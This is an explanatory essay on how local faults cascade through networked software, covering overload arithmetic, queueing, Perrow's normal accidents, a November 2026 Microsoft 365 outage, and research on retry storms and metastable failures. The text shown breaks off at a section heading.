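# Cascading failures in networked software: how local faults spread, why operators respond too late, and what AI agents change

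## What a cascading failure is

In a cascading failure, one component of a system stops working and causes others to stop, which in turn bring down more. Such failures occur in power grids, financial markets, and software that runs across many computers. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in Google's handbook for the engineers who run its services, describes the failure as growing over time through positive feedback, with each loss making the next more likely. In the chapter's example, a service runs as several identical copies. When one copy fails from overload, the rest take on its share of the work, which brings each of them closer to overload. This can continue until every copy has failed.

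### A small shop

An imaginary online shop has a website that shows products and accepts orders, a separate payment service that charges cards, and a database that records orders and stock. These run on servers, which are computers that do work when other computers send them messages. Three servers run the website, two run the payment service, and two hold the database, with one in use and the other keeping a standby copy.

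A request is a message that calls for work. When a shopper presses "buy", the browser sends a request to a website server, which sends one to the payment service. The payment service contacts the card company and writes the result into the database. The answers come back along the same path. The website has a dependency on the payment service, meaning it needs that service to do its job, and the payment service has a dependency on the database.

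A server can only handle so many requests at once. Say each website server has 100 slots, so the site as a whole has 300, and any request beyond that waits in a queue. A purchase occupies its slot until the payment service answers, even though the website server has nothing to do in the meantime. To keep a slot from staying occupied forever, programmers set a timeout: after thirty seconds, say, the server treats the request as failed and frees the slot. (A timeout is a crude instrument. The payment service may be dead, or slow, or it may have charged the card and lost only the answer, and from the website's side all of these look alike.)

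A load balancer is a program that distributes incoming requests among the website servers. Every few seconds it runs a health check, an automatic test of whether a server should keep receiving requests. If a server fails several checks in a row, the load balancer stops sending it requests. The database uses failover, the automatic transfer of work from a failed component to a working one. If the main database stops, the standby takes over. Both mechanisms depend on tests that can miss a fault. For example, a server can return its test page promptly while every purchase on it hangs.

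Finally, the control plane is the software that configures, starts and repairs the system, for example by installing new versions and starting replacement machines. Shoppers' requests never pass through it, so if it breaks on a quiet afternoon, the shop keeps selling, and the staff may not notice until a server dies and isn't replaced. But a wrong instruction from the control plane can reach every server at once.

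### One fault, followed through

Engineers who study dependable systems distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which mean roughly the same thing in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is the event in which a service stops doing what it should. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error.

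Suppose each payment server keeps 50 open connections to the database and reuses them. The fault is a mistake in the code for declined cards, which never releases the connection after the card company refuses a payment. In the taxonomy's terms, the fault is dormant as long as every card is accepted. The first declined card activates it, and the server now lists a connection as busy when no purchase is using it. This is an error, but nobody outside the server can see it because the other 49 connections are enough to handle the purchases.

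Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never cause a failure, because the system overwrites the wrong state or never needs it. The shop avoids failure this way for a long time. It handles 800 purchases a day, 400 on each payment server. If one card in twenty is declined, each server loses 20 connections by evening. A routine restart every night restores them all, so the fault could stay in the code for years.

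Then the shop holds a sale, and ten purchases arrive every second. Each payment server now loses a connection every four seconds and has none left after 200 seconds. At that point the payment service has failed, because each new purchase waits for a connection that never becomes free.

The payment service's failure is an external fault for the website. A purchase normally takes about a second, so ten purchases a second occupy about ten of the website's 300 slots. Now each purchase holds its slot for the full thirty-second timeout, so ten purchases a second fill all 300. People who only want to look at a pair of shoes cannot load the page, although it needs nothing from the payment service.

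According to the taxonomy, an outside fault can do harm only where the receiving system already has a weakness that lets it in. In this last step, the weakness is that purchases may occupy every slot on the website. Avižienis and colleagues describe dependence as ranging from total, where any failure of B makes A fail, to none. They define trust as accepted dependence, and observe that the acceptance can be unthinking. The shop's programmers set no limit on how many slots purchases could occupy, so browsing came to depend on card payments, probably without their ever deciding that it should.

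### Why spare copies sometimes do nothing

The failure's spread from the payment service to the website was a cascade. The shop had bought two payment servers so that one could cover for the other, but both failed together because they ran the same code and received the same mix of cards. Neither had to bring the other down. This is a common-cause failure, in which many components fail together because they share a defect or receive the same bad input.

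As an invented example, suppose each of the three website servers is down 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons such as a worn-out disk or a loose cable. The chance that all three are down at once is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, which is about 32 seconds a year. These probabilities can be multiplied only because the failures are independent. A fourth server would cut the 32 seconds to a third of a second. Now suppose a defect in the software they all run also stops them all for one hour each year. That hour is more than a hundred times as long as the 32 seconds, and a fourth server with the same software would not shorten it.

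Failover has the same weakness. If an order contains a character that crashes the database program, the main database goes down and the standby takes over as intended. The website then resends the unfinished order, and the standby crashes too.

In a cascade, spare copies help only as long as the survivors have room for the extra work. An engineer choosing a remedy therefore needs to know whether the failure is a cascade or a shared defect, but the alarms may look much the same in both. Timing gives some indication, because a shared defect tends to show up everywhere at about the same moment, while a cascade moves along the dependencies from one service to the next. Timing isn't a conclusive test, since one outage can contain both, as in the shop example. Avižienis and colleagues also note that related faults, which usually produce similar errors, sometimes produce different ones, and that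 unrelated faults sometimes produce errors that look identical.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The shop's collapse is easy to follow in hindsight, but it is harder to say whether anyone could have foreseen it or stopped it within those few minutes. The best-known analysis of this question comes from outside computing, in the sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow developed it after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which much of the reactor core melted.

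Perrow's argument rests on two properties of systems, complex interactions and tight coupling. *Accidents, Normal*, his later encyclopedia entry, describes both. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another through feedback loops and shared connections, and operators have to infer the system's condition from indirect readings. Small failures can then combine in ways that no designer anticipated. In a tightly coupled system, steps can't be delayed and must happen in a fixed order, there is little slack, and the only substitutes are those built in beforehand. Complexity makes failures hard to foresee or understand, and tight coupling lets them spread before anyone has worked out what is happening. Perrow holds that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident, however hard people try to prevent it. He calls such accidents "normal" because they belong to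 the nature of the system, though they may be very rare.

A system can have either property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled. If a teacher falls ill, someone else takes the class, and correcting a bad decision can usually wait until a later meeting.

Four things went wrong at Three Mile Island, and Perrow argues that the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by cutting back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do. Perrow writes in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that operators facing an incomprehensible event usually assume something more familiar is happening and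 act on that assumption.

In 1977 operators at a plant in Ohio had made the same move with the cooling water, at low power and without damage. Engineers at the company that built both reactors had written a memo urging it to alert its customers, but the memo was still being passed between departments when the Pennsylvania accident happened. Perrow objects to calling this bad communication because the industry already had too many warnings, with some 2,000 event reports a year going to the regulator, and only hindsight shows which one mattered.

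The theory applies fairly easily to software. In the post *normal accidents*, Nygard (2007), who wrote a book on building robust software, describes interactive complexity as internal linkages that operators cannot see. That description fits the shop's slots and connections fairly well. Perrow's own entry lists software failures among the newer risky systems.

In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserves the term "normal accident" for cases where everyone tries very hard to be safe and the system fails anyway. He excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he blames on bad management. Even Three Mile Island is a doubtful case by that standard, since he writes in an encyclopedia entry that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. This narrow definition makes the idea difficult to test, because a critic can find some negligence behind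 almost any disaster. Interactive complexity and tight coupling are more useful for describing where small failures grow than for proving that they must grow.

### The reply from high-reliability research

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley looked for organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) covers a Californian electricity grid, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. The carriers are the most surprising. Half the officers leave each year and almost the whole crew changes about every forty months, yet young and largely inexperienced people launch and land jets on a short, moving deck with very few disasters. The researchers credit constant training and senior enlisted specialists who pass on unwritten knowledge.

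Rochlin and colleagues also describe an answer to a dilemma that troubled Perrow. Tight coupling seems to require central command because there is no time for discussion, but complexity seems to require local judgement because only the people close to a fault can make sense of it. Perrow doubted that an organisation could have both. The carriers have a steep military hierarchy on paper, but Rochlin and colleagues found that the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority, and the duty, to halt flight operations immediately, and that nobody punishes him if he turns out to be wrong.

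Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) are unconvinced, arguing in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the systems in these studies were never tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, so a controller's mistake can be corrected before it causes harm. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can delay its planes or send them elsewhere. On this reading, the safe organisations support Perrow's theory, and Perrow cites air traffic control as a system that became safer by loosening its coupling.

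This objection seems right, and it applies more strongly to software than to ships. Work on a flight deck can stop safely, at least for a while, but stopping a payment service is itself the failure everyone was trying to avoid. A rule that anyone may halt the system is therefore less useful for a payment service.

Dulac and colleagues also fault Perrow for considering redundancy, meaning spare parts and backup devices, as the only engineering remedy, when designers can also simplify a system or decouple its parts. This is a little unfair to Perrow, whose later writing recommends building systems from modules so that a failure in one does not spread. Both sides treat coupling as something designers choose, usually for speed or economy. The shop could loosen its coupling by accepting orders at once and charging the cards later. It would then keep selling through a payment outage, but some orders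 would never be paid for.

### How faults spread

Faults spread through networked software in several ways. When a server fails, its work moves to other servers, which can overload them. Retries, which repeat requests that failed or took too long, multiply the work when the system has the least capacity for it. They can cause a metastable failure, which sustains itself after its original cause is gone. Failures also spread from a service to everything that depends on it, for example from the payment service to the website. A shared update can put the same defect on every machine at once. The resulting failures have a common cause, even if each then starts its own cascade. Faults also spread through messages when one machine accepts bad data or malicious code from another and sends it on.

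Some of the programs that exchange such messages are now AI agents, in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. In the shop, one agent might read the alarms and write a diagnosis, and a second might restart servers based on that diagnosis.

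## Overload: how failed servers pass their load to the rest

Overload is the most common cause of cascading failures, according to Google's chapter on the subject. Servers in a large service fail all the time, but users rarely notice because the remaining servers have enough spare capacity to take on the extra work. Simple arithmetic gives the number of servers that can fail before that capacity runs out.

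### How many servers can fail

Suppose a service has 100 identical servers that share the traffic evenly, and each is busy 70% of the time (a utilisation of 70%). Together they do the work of 70 fully busy servers. If 14 fail, the other 86 have to do the same work, so their utilisation rises to 70/86, or about 81%, and the service is still healthy.

Suppose, though, that a server stops working once its utilisation passes 90%. It might answer so slowly that it fails its health checks and the load balancer drops it, or the requests waiting in its queue might use up its memory and crash the program. Seventy-eight servers can carry the traffic at just under 90%, so the service survives the loss of 22. Losing a 23rd pushes the remaining 77 to 90.9%. One of them then fails, perhaps because it received some heavy requests, and the load on the other 76 rises to 92.1%, causing another to fail.

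Each failure adds more load to the remaining servers than the one before, because fewer are left to share the lost work. The first of the 100 servers to fail added 0.7 percentage points to the utilisation of each of the others, while the drop from 77 servers to 76 added 1.2. Once half the servers have failed, the rest receive 140% of the work they can handle. The collapse continues until the traffic stops or every server has failed.

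If servers run at utilisation u and fail above a limit c, the service can lose a fraction 1 − u/c of them without overloading the rest. For the invented service, that is 22%. Running at 50% utilisation would raise it to 44%, while running at 85%, which is cheaper, would cut it to under 6%. Small services need more slack. With the same limit, the shop's three website servers would each have to stay below 60% for any two to carry the whole load.

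These figures are somewhat optimistic because they hold only if the load balancer splits the work equally. In practice, some servers will pass the limit while the average load is still below it.

### Why delay rises so steeply

Servers usually slow down before they fail. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a formula for how much. In its simplest model, one server handles one request at a time, and both the arrival times of requests and the time each one takes to process are random. S is the average time the server spends on a request, and R is the average time from a request's arrival until its answer is ready, including the wait.

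A new request finds some number of others ahead of it, on average N. It waits about N × S for them and then needs S for itself, so R = S + N × S. The average number of requests present also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one stays, a rule that queueing theorists call Little's law. (If ten people enter a shop every minute and each stays two minutes, there are about twenty people inside.) Since the arrival rate multiplied by S is the utilisation u, N × S is the same as u × R. That gives R = S + u × R, which rearranges to:

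R = S / (1 − u)

At 70% utilisation, a response takes 3.3 service times. It takes 5.4 at 81%, 10 at 90% and 20 at 95%. When the invented service loses 14 servers and utilisation rises from 70% to 81%, the work on each remaining server rises by about a sixth, but the response time rises by more than 60%. If a request needs 50 milliseconds of work, the user waits 269 milliseconds instead of 167, and probably doesn't notice.

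At 100% the formula has no answer, because the queue never settles to an average length. If a server can finish 100 requests a second but receives 110, it has 600 waiting after a minute, and the newest will wait six seconds.

Real servers handle many requests at once, so as load grows, the delay stays close to the service time for longer and then rises more abruptly. Users get fast responses on most days, but rising response times give operators less warning that the limit is near.

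### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 and 13 November 2026, an overload of this kind spread through the servers in front of Microsoft 365, a package of email, chat and office programs. Its email service, Exchange Online, was down worldwide for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Users in more than 70 countries reported problems. In Britain, some hospitals cancelled operations and some staff went back to paper records. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated the losses at about $7 billion.

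Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (final version, 20 November 2026) attributes the Outlook and Teams outage to a latent defect in the network gateway, the group of servers that connections pass through on their way to Exchange Online and many other services. The defect involved a lock, which lets only one task at a time use a shared resource. When too many tasks need the same lock, they pile up waiting for it, a problem called lock contention. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, this happened inside a Windows process that handles incoming connections, and it used up the servers' processing power and memory. Microsoft had introduced the defect in July, in a fix it wrote specifically for the gateway servers.

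At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, about 15 hours before the outage, a routing problem in the eastern United States caused timeouts in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings service. Automatic failover moved the Teams traffic onto the gateway that also served Exchange Online. In the following hours, isolated servers began failing in some regions, according to Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*.

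Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was also out of service. The preliminary report attributed this to an unrelated issue from the day before, but the final report calls it planned maintenance. IBTimes UK adds that Microsoft was installing the latest version of its service. Then North American traffic reached its daily peak.

Microsoft says these conditions, even combined, were within normal limits and would not have caused a disruption without the defect. The invented service shows how that can be true. With 14 of its 100 servers missing, it runs at 81%, which is safe if servers fail above 90%. If a defect makes them fail above 80% instead, the same loss starts a collapse. Operators who still assume the 90% limit will think they can lose eight more servers when they have already lost too many.

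The main incident began at 16:20 UTC. As servers stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic management sent their requests to the remaining ones, which then hit the same defect. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers in North America were unresponsive, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), a summary of the final report. Early accounts applied that figure to the whole gateway. If all the traffic had stayed on the remaining fifth, each server would have received about five times the load it carried when all were running.

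The outage was both a common-cause failure and a cascade. Gateway servers around the world had carried the same dormant defect for more than three months, and the load from failed servers then triggered it on one machine after another. More servers of the same kind would have delayed the collapse, but they would have had the defect too. Having a different kind of server helped more. Microsoft describes its two gateway systems as independent and heterogeneous, and Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered earlier because they could switch to the other one. Exchange Online could not switch "for scale reasons", according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

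### Why the partitions did not hold

Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of capacity units, which are supposed to keep a failure in one group of servers from spreading to the others, but they did not contain this one. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who published a summary of the preliminary findings, attributed this to "a separate issue" that he did not describe, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

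The final report gives at least part of the explanation. IBTimes UK reports that when North America ran out of working capacity, the traffic moved to other regions and the disruption spread around the world. Rerouting traffic is sensible when a region has lost its power supply, because the requests themselves are harmless. In November, however, the extra load made the servers fail, so rerouting carried the problem across the partitions. Microsoft's planned changes are consistent with this reading. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026), they include smaller failure zones, separate partitions of gateway capacity, and a different way of distributing traffic.

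The rerouting mechanism's good record may explain why such a large company hadn't noticed the danger in it. Lamanna later said that the component had been through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures", according to an internal memo reported by IBTimes UK. That record is good evidence that the gateway can cope with small failures, but much weaker evidence about what happens when most of a region goes down, because the extra load on each remaining server grows faster and faster as servers fail.

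### Why weeks of testing missed the defect

Microsoft released the July change in stages over several weeks, starting with a few machines. Nothing went wrong during the rollout or in the three months after it. A staged rollout can reveal only the harm that occurs while engineers are still releasing the change and watching for trouble. This defect caused harm only when heavy traffic, additional load from Teams and reduced capacity coincided, which happened in November.

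Microsoft's load tests, in which engineers send artificial traffic to a server to see how much it can take, missed the lock contention. The test traffic differed from real traffic, and the tests ran mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores, the parts of a processor that work independently. The contention was worse on newer machines with more cores.

Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose each request needs 4 milliseconds of a core's time and holds a certain lock for 0.1 milliseconds of that. Only one request can hold the lock at a time, so a server can process at most 10,000 requests a second, however many cores it has. A server with 16 cores can process 4,000 requests a second, so even in the heaviest load test its lock is busy only 40% of the time, and few requests wait for it.

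A server with 64 cores could process 16,000 requests a second if the lock allowed it. At 9,600 requests a second, its cores are only 60% busy, so an operator who watches only the processors would think the server has plenty of spare capacity. But the lock is 96% busy, and by the queueing formula, a request takes 25 times as long to get through it as it would with no other requests waiting. If traffic reaches 10,000 requests a second, the queue grows without limit.

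Lock contention can get worse on a machine with more cores, because more requests can compete for the same lock at once. The tests on weak hardware could therefore have gone on for months without finding the problem. Such tests are a reasonable way to check raw speed, since a program that copes on a slow machine should cope on a fast one.

### Why recovery took a day

In its first public updates, Microsoft blamed "elevated load" in several regions, according to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours*. By 19:20 UTC, three hours after the first high-priority alert, engineers had established that total traffic had not risen. Many servers were missing, and the others were handling their work. The mistake is easy to make because each working server receives far more requests than usual whether the public has sent more or other servers have failed. Engineers can tell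 the two apart only by checking total traffic across all servers.

Engineers did not discover until about 00:30 UTC that competing processes were blocking the connections. Before then, they had restarted servers and tried to bypass faulty components without much success. They exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats during the outage. An internal memo described by IBTimes UK called the response a "fog of war", with diagnostic data scattered across several tracking systems.

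Microsoft said early on that the outage was "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI", and the final report again ruled out both a cyberattack and AI tools as causes. Microsoft was judging its own systems and sells both security and AI products, so it has an interest in that finding. Still, a faulty fix, a routine failover and a busy afternoon are enough to explain the sequence of events without an attacker or an AI system.

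Restarted servers stopped responding again as soon as traffic reached them, so finding the cause did not bring the service back. Suppose the invented service has 20 of its 100 servers left and still gets enough traffic to keep 70 fully busy. If an engineer repairs one more server, it joins a group of 21 and immediately receives more than three times the work it can do. Repairing servers one at a time therefore doesn't help, and the operator has to either bring back 58 at about the same moment, for a total of 78, or hold back most of the traffic until enough are running.

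Microsoft's engineers limited certain kinds of traffic, switched off some of the automatic redirection and added virtual machines for extra capacity. The company's automated recovery processes were not built for a failure this broad, and its usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was months old. Engineers wrote an update to restore the earlier code and began applying it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November.

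According to El Cronista, engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it from its failed state, apply the patch, restart it again and return it to the pool. They worked in big batches, which iTnews reports sometimes covered over half of a region's servers. Asia Pacific was among the first regions to stabilise, and the main impact ended at 16:10 UTC. Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on 14 November, after a period of monitoring and clearing queued mail.

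Microsoft extended the period for retrying email delivery from 24 to 48 hours, and IBTimes UK reports that all queued business messages eventually arrived, although some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired. Mail servers outside Microsoft had kept resending undelivered messages throughout the outage, so each restored server received a backlog of mail as soon as it came online.

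## Retries and failures that continue after their cause is gone

Most programs retry when a request fails or gets no answer, as the outside mail servers did when they kept resending messages during the Microsoft 365 outage. Retrying usually works because most network failures are brief. A message goes missing, or a server restarts just as a request arrives, and a second attempt succeeds. If one attempt in a hundred fails, two in a row fail only once in ten thousand, and retries add about 1% to the traffic.

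During an overload, attempts at the same request don't fail independently. If one fails because the server has too much work, a retry a second later will probably fail too, so a client limited to four attempts will use all four. Traffic can then rise to four times its usual level.

Retries at several layers also multiply one another. Suppose the shop's browser page, website and payment service each make up to four attempts, and the database stops answering. The payment service tries the database four times, then returns an error to the website. The website calls the payment service four times before giving up, which causes 16 attempts on the database. The browser also tries the whole purchase four times, so one press of the "buy" button sends 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the database. Four attempts is a modest limit for each program, and only someone who reads all three programs together would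 notice the total.

Everyday measurements make retries look better than they are. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, points out in *Metastability and Distributed Systems* (2021) that adding retries lowers the daily error rate. A team that reviews this rate every week will conclude that it is improving the system, but the same change can turn a small outage into a sudden storm of retries.

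### Metastable failures

An ordinary overload ends when the extra traffic does. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) describe metastable failures, in which the overload continues after its cause is gone. The system starts in a vulnerable state, in which it handles its normal load but may not recover from a temporary overload. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic, then overloads the system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded.

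*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) builds on this account. The slides for the talk describe a server that can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A background task temporarily cuts its capacity to 600. Clients time out and retry, which doubles the traffic to 1,400. When the background task ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the clients keep retrying because that is no longer enough to handle the traffic.

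A server in this condition can look healthy. Brooker describes one that completes requests as fast as ever, but its goodput, the useful part of its work, is zero because every client stops waiting before its answer arrives.

Operators often choose to run in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache (a store of recent answers) that handles 90% of requests, it can support 3,000. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 reach the database, which starts to time out. In the version that Bronson and colleagues studied, the timeouts also prevented answers from coming back to refill the cache, and this loop kept the database overloaded without needing retries.

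Bronson and colleagues regard the feedback loop as the root cause, because many different triggers can start the same loop. If an engineer fixes only the trigger, a different trigger will probably cause the failure again. Brooker agrees, but thinks they overstate how new the idea is, since control engineers and people who study hospitals have long known about similar problems.

### A retry storm, step by step

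*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a retry storm with a server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. The server handles requests in order of arrival, and its queue has no limit. A program called the retrier stands in for all the clients. It sends each request, then resends it every four steps until the server answers. In the simulation, a small surge in traffic causes a brief disruption, but a larger one makes the number of unanswered requests grow without limit, even after traffic returns to 30 requests per step.

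The boundary is a queue of roughly 140 requests, which the server takes four steps to clear at 35 requests a step. Once the queue is longer than that, a new request is still waiting when its first retry goes out, so the server receives it at least twice. The server then does the same work again, because it can't detect that the retry duplicates a request it has already answered or still has in its queue.

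| Requests in the queue | Wait, in steps | Times each request is sent | Requests reaching the server per step | Useful answers per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 140 | under 4 | 1 | 30 | up to 35 |
| 140 to 280 | 4 to 8 | 2 | 60 | about 17 |
| 280 to 420 | 8 to 12 | 3 | 90 | about 12 |
| 420 to 560 | 12 to 16 | 4 | 120 | about 9 |

Suppose new requests jump from 30 to 65 a step, so the queue grows by 30 each step and holds 120 requests after four steps. The wait is about three and a half steps, so no request is sent twice. When the surge ends, the server can handle five more requests a step than it receives, so it clears the queue in 24 steps.

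If the surge lasts a fifth step, the queue reaches 150. Here too it then shrinks, to about 130, because the first retries aren't due yet. An operator who checked at this point would have good reason to think the trouble was over. Then about 80 retries arrive within two or three steps and push the queue to around 200. From then on, every new request waits long enough to produce a retry. Users are again sending 30 new requests a step, but retries bring the total to 60, and the server can process only 35.

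(These figures treat traffic as a smooth flow. In a simulation that counts single messages, the boundary might fall slightly earlier or later.)

Huang and colleagues give a general rule for safe load. If a feedback loop can multiply the work by at most some factor, a system whose normal load is below its capacity divided by that factor will always recover once the trigger is gone. If retries are unlimited, no load is safe. With at most two retries, each request can reach the server three times, so the server in the example would be safe below 35/3, or about 12 requests a step. Its normal load is 30, far above that limit.

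### How common these failures are

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for signs of metastable failure: a temporary trigger, something that multiplied the work or kept the system degraded afterwards, and typical repairs such as load shedding (deliberately refusing some requests). They count 22 incidents at 11 organisations. Their table of public reports lists 21, and the other is apparently a case at Twitter that they describe from inside the company.

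More than a third of these outages with a known duration lasted between four and ten hours, and one at IBM lasted over three days. Retries sustained more than half of the outages. About 45% of the triggers were either engineers' mistakes, such as a faulty configuration, or unnoticed bugs. About 35% of the outages involved a spike in load, and many had more than one trigger.

By the same count, at least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the decade before the survey were metastable failures. AWS had another in October 2025, when the system that manages leases on its physical servers collapsed. The four-in-15 figure is probably the survey's most useful, because it gives metastable failures as a share of a defined group of outages. The 22 incidents can't show what share of all software failures are metastable, since companies tend to publish reports only on serious outages. The reports also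 vary in detail, and Huang and colleagues mark several cases as only plausible.

The shortest incident in the table lasted about ten minutes, on a database cluster that normally ran at 10% to 30% of its capacity. Retries multiplied the work there too, but the cluster had enough spare capacity to absorb them. It recovered by itself when the trigger was removed, so the incident wasn't a metastable failure by Bronson and colleagues' definition.

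Some of the loops had little to do with retries. At Spotify, the music service, one outage got worse because servers wrote extra log entries for every request that timed out. The Twitter case involved garbage collection, in which a program pauses some of its work to find memory it no longer needs. A longer queue used more memory, which made garbage collection take longer. That slowed the program's work and made the queue even longer. Engineers started the loop by running a load test on a busy day. They shed load three times, but the success rate stayed below its target until they restarted the service.

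### Predicting a metastable failure

Finding vulnerable systems before they fail by testing every combination of queue length, timeout and number of retries on real servers would take far too long. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at AWS, propose a series of tools instead. A mathematical model checks many settings in seconds. A simulator examines the suspicious ones in minutes, and an emulator then runs them for hours on real infrastructure with an imitation service. Only the settings that still look dangerous are stress-tested on the real system.

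Their example is a server that can answer 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. The team simulated a surge to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, followed by half an hour at the normal rate. The server never recovered when its queue could hold 150 requests, but it did when the limit was 35.

The shorter queue helps because it keeps the wait below the timeout. A request at the end of a queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, and by then its client has given up on the first attempt ten seconds earlier. At the end of a queue of 35, a request waits three and a half seconds, so its client is still waiting for the answer. Here the long queue makes the server spend its time on requests that clients have already abandoned, even though it appears to leave room for busy periods.

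The server in this example normally runs at half its capacity. That much slack would protect a larger service well against losing some of its servers, but it doesn't protect against retries, because five retries per request can turn 5 requests a second into 30.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, by Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), adds retries to the simple queueing model behind the formula R = S / (1 − u). The simple model has no metastable failures, because a full queue always tends to drain as long as requests arrive more slowly than the server can answer them. The extended model tracks both the length of the queue and the number of failed requests waiting to be retried. For each combination of the two, it calculates which way the system is most likely to move. A map of these directions, drawn as arrows, shows one region where the system tends towards an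 empty queue and another where the queue tends to stay full.

The model's test case is a server with a capacity of 10 requests a second and a normal load of 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds and retry three times. In a simulation, 200 seconds of traffic at 20 requests a second filled the queue to about 100, and the queue was still full ten minutes after the surge ended.

The model also predicts the average time a full queue takes to return to its usual length. This time grows with the number of requests the queue can hold, and it rises sharply when that number reaches about 75. Operators can use the same calculation to check whether a proposed repair will work. It predicts that cutting new requests from 9.5 to 8 a second lets the server recover quickly, and a simulation confirmed this. The rule from Huang and colleagues would guarantee recovery only below 2.5 requests a second, because three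 retries can multiply the load by four. At least in this case, operators who followed that rule would turn away far more customers than necessary. The smaller cut probably works because a queue of 100 requests means a wait of ten seconds, which is only just beyond the timeout.

The uncorrected model can be well off, so Alvaro and colleagues adjust it with data from short simulations. The simulator has errors too. Isaacs and colleagues found that retries made up a 20% larger share of requests in the emulator than in the simulator after the surge, and they hadn't yet found out why. Both papers report that small models, with no more than about three servers or services, reproduce many problems found in real systems, but the evidence comes from inside a large cloud company and outsiders can't easily check it. Isaacs and colleagues concede that operators find a prediction of little practical use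 until a stress test on the actual system confirms it.

### Is overload the cause?

Most of this work describes a metastable failure as an overload that sustains itself. Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Metastability* that the original description is too vague to help anyone search a system for such failures, and that later ones are too narrow because they cover only load spikes, lost capacity or retry storms. Using a simple model of how work flows between components, they prove that a metastable failure requires a feedback cycle. A cycle alone isn't enough. Any queue contains one, because requests left over from one round return in the next, but a plain queue has no metastable state.

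Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2026) add the requirement that each component in the cycle, taken alone, works to return itself to normal after a disturbance, but can push the next component further from normal in doing so. They call this arrangement a metastable fault. In the retry storm, neither the server nor the retrier has a bug in the usual sense. The server returns to normal by working through its queue, and the retrier by getting answers to its unanswered requests. But when the retrier resends a request, it lengthens the server's queue, and when the server answers a retry of a request it has already answered, the number of unanswered requests stays the same.

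In one formal model, every metastable failure provably requires a metastable fault. A system can have the fault and never fail, because the outcome depends on the order in which the components act. Engineers can therefore look for these faults before an outage by checking, for each pair of components, whether one's normal response to trouble could make things worse for the other.

Their main evidence against the overload view is an incident on a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called a cluster manager was supposed to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server regularly sent it a message, called a heartbeat, to show that it was still running. If a server's heartbeats stopped, the manager put that server to sleep and woke an idle one.

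Then several servers crashed. The remaining ones became so busy that they missed heartbeats, and the manager put them to sleep as well. Servers went to sleep quickly but took longer to wake, so for a while very few were active. Those that woke were immediately overloaded, missed their own heartbeats and went back to sleep. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered.

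The case is weaker evidence against the overload view than it first appears. An observer would notice oscillation, but each turn of the loop depends on overloaded servers missing heartbeats. Huang and colleagues already include loops that reduce a system's capacity, and a manager that puts working servers to sleep seems to fit that description. Bronson and colleagues had also placed the cause in the loop, so the complaint that earlier work offers no insight into causes is somewhat unfair.

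The newer account still helps in choosing a repair. Farahbakhsh and colleagues redesigned the manager to delay each sleep command until the replacement servers have had time to wake, whereas someone who thought only about load would add servers or turn players away. They prove that the redesigned version recovers. The delay must be longer than the time needed to wake a server plus the time the manager waits for a heartbeat. The proof assumes that servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough of them are active, which is optimistic if they still have a backlog.

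A search for such loops can also miss those that involve something few software designers would think to model, such as room temperature. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite an incident in which a data centre's air conditioning failed and a processor overheated. A temperature-control program put the server to sleep. The load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot.

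### Shedding load, waiting longer, or serving first attempts first

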